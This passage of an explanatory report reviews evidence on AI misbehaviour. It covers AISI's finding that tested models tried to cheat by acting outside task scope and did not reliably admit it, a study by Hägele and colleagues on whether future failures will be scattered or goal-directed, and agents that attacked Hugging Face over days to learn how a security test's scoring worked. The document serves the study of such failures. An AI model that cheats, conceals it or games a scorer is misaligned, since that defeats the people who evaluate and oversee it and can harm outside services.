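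Some misconduct is common to many models, though. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating (taking actions outside the scope of a task) tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, so a reviewer that relies on asking them would miss some cases.

### Whether future failures will be scattered or repeatable

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to be mostly inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In addition to measuring bias and variance, they argue that it is hard to train a system to pursue any single goal consistently, because very few of the ways a complex system can behave amount to pursuing one goal. Small random deviations also build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. In one experiment, they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a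 program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size. They appeared to learn the goal before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

If this pattern holds for advanced agents, having copies of an agent vote before each action could prevent many failures, provided the copies can recognise an acceptable action. But the experiment gave the networks the right goal, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that training may reward something other than what the developers intended. As models become more capable, their random errors and their departures from the training goal may both shrink, leaving mistakes in the goal as the main source of failure. More capable copies would then agree more often on the wrong action.

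The Hugging Face attack fits this second view. The creators of the security test estimate that about 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the required way. Many agents given such tasks looked for ways to trick the scoring program, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. These agents pursued one aim for days, which is hard to explain as random error.

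Incidents like these are a biased sample. An agent that keeps up an attack for days is more likely to prompt an investigation than one that misbehaves briefly and behaves well when rerun. Anthropic also began its replays at a point that it knew had preceded an attack. To estimate how much misaligned behaviour is repeatable, researchers would have to replay agents from randomly chosen points in ordinary runs, including runs where nothing went wrong.
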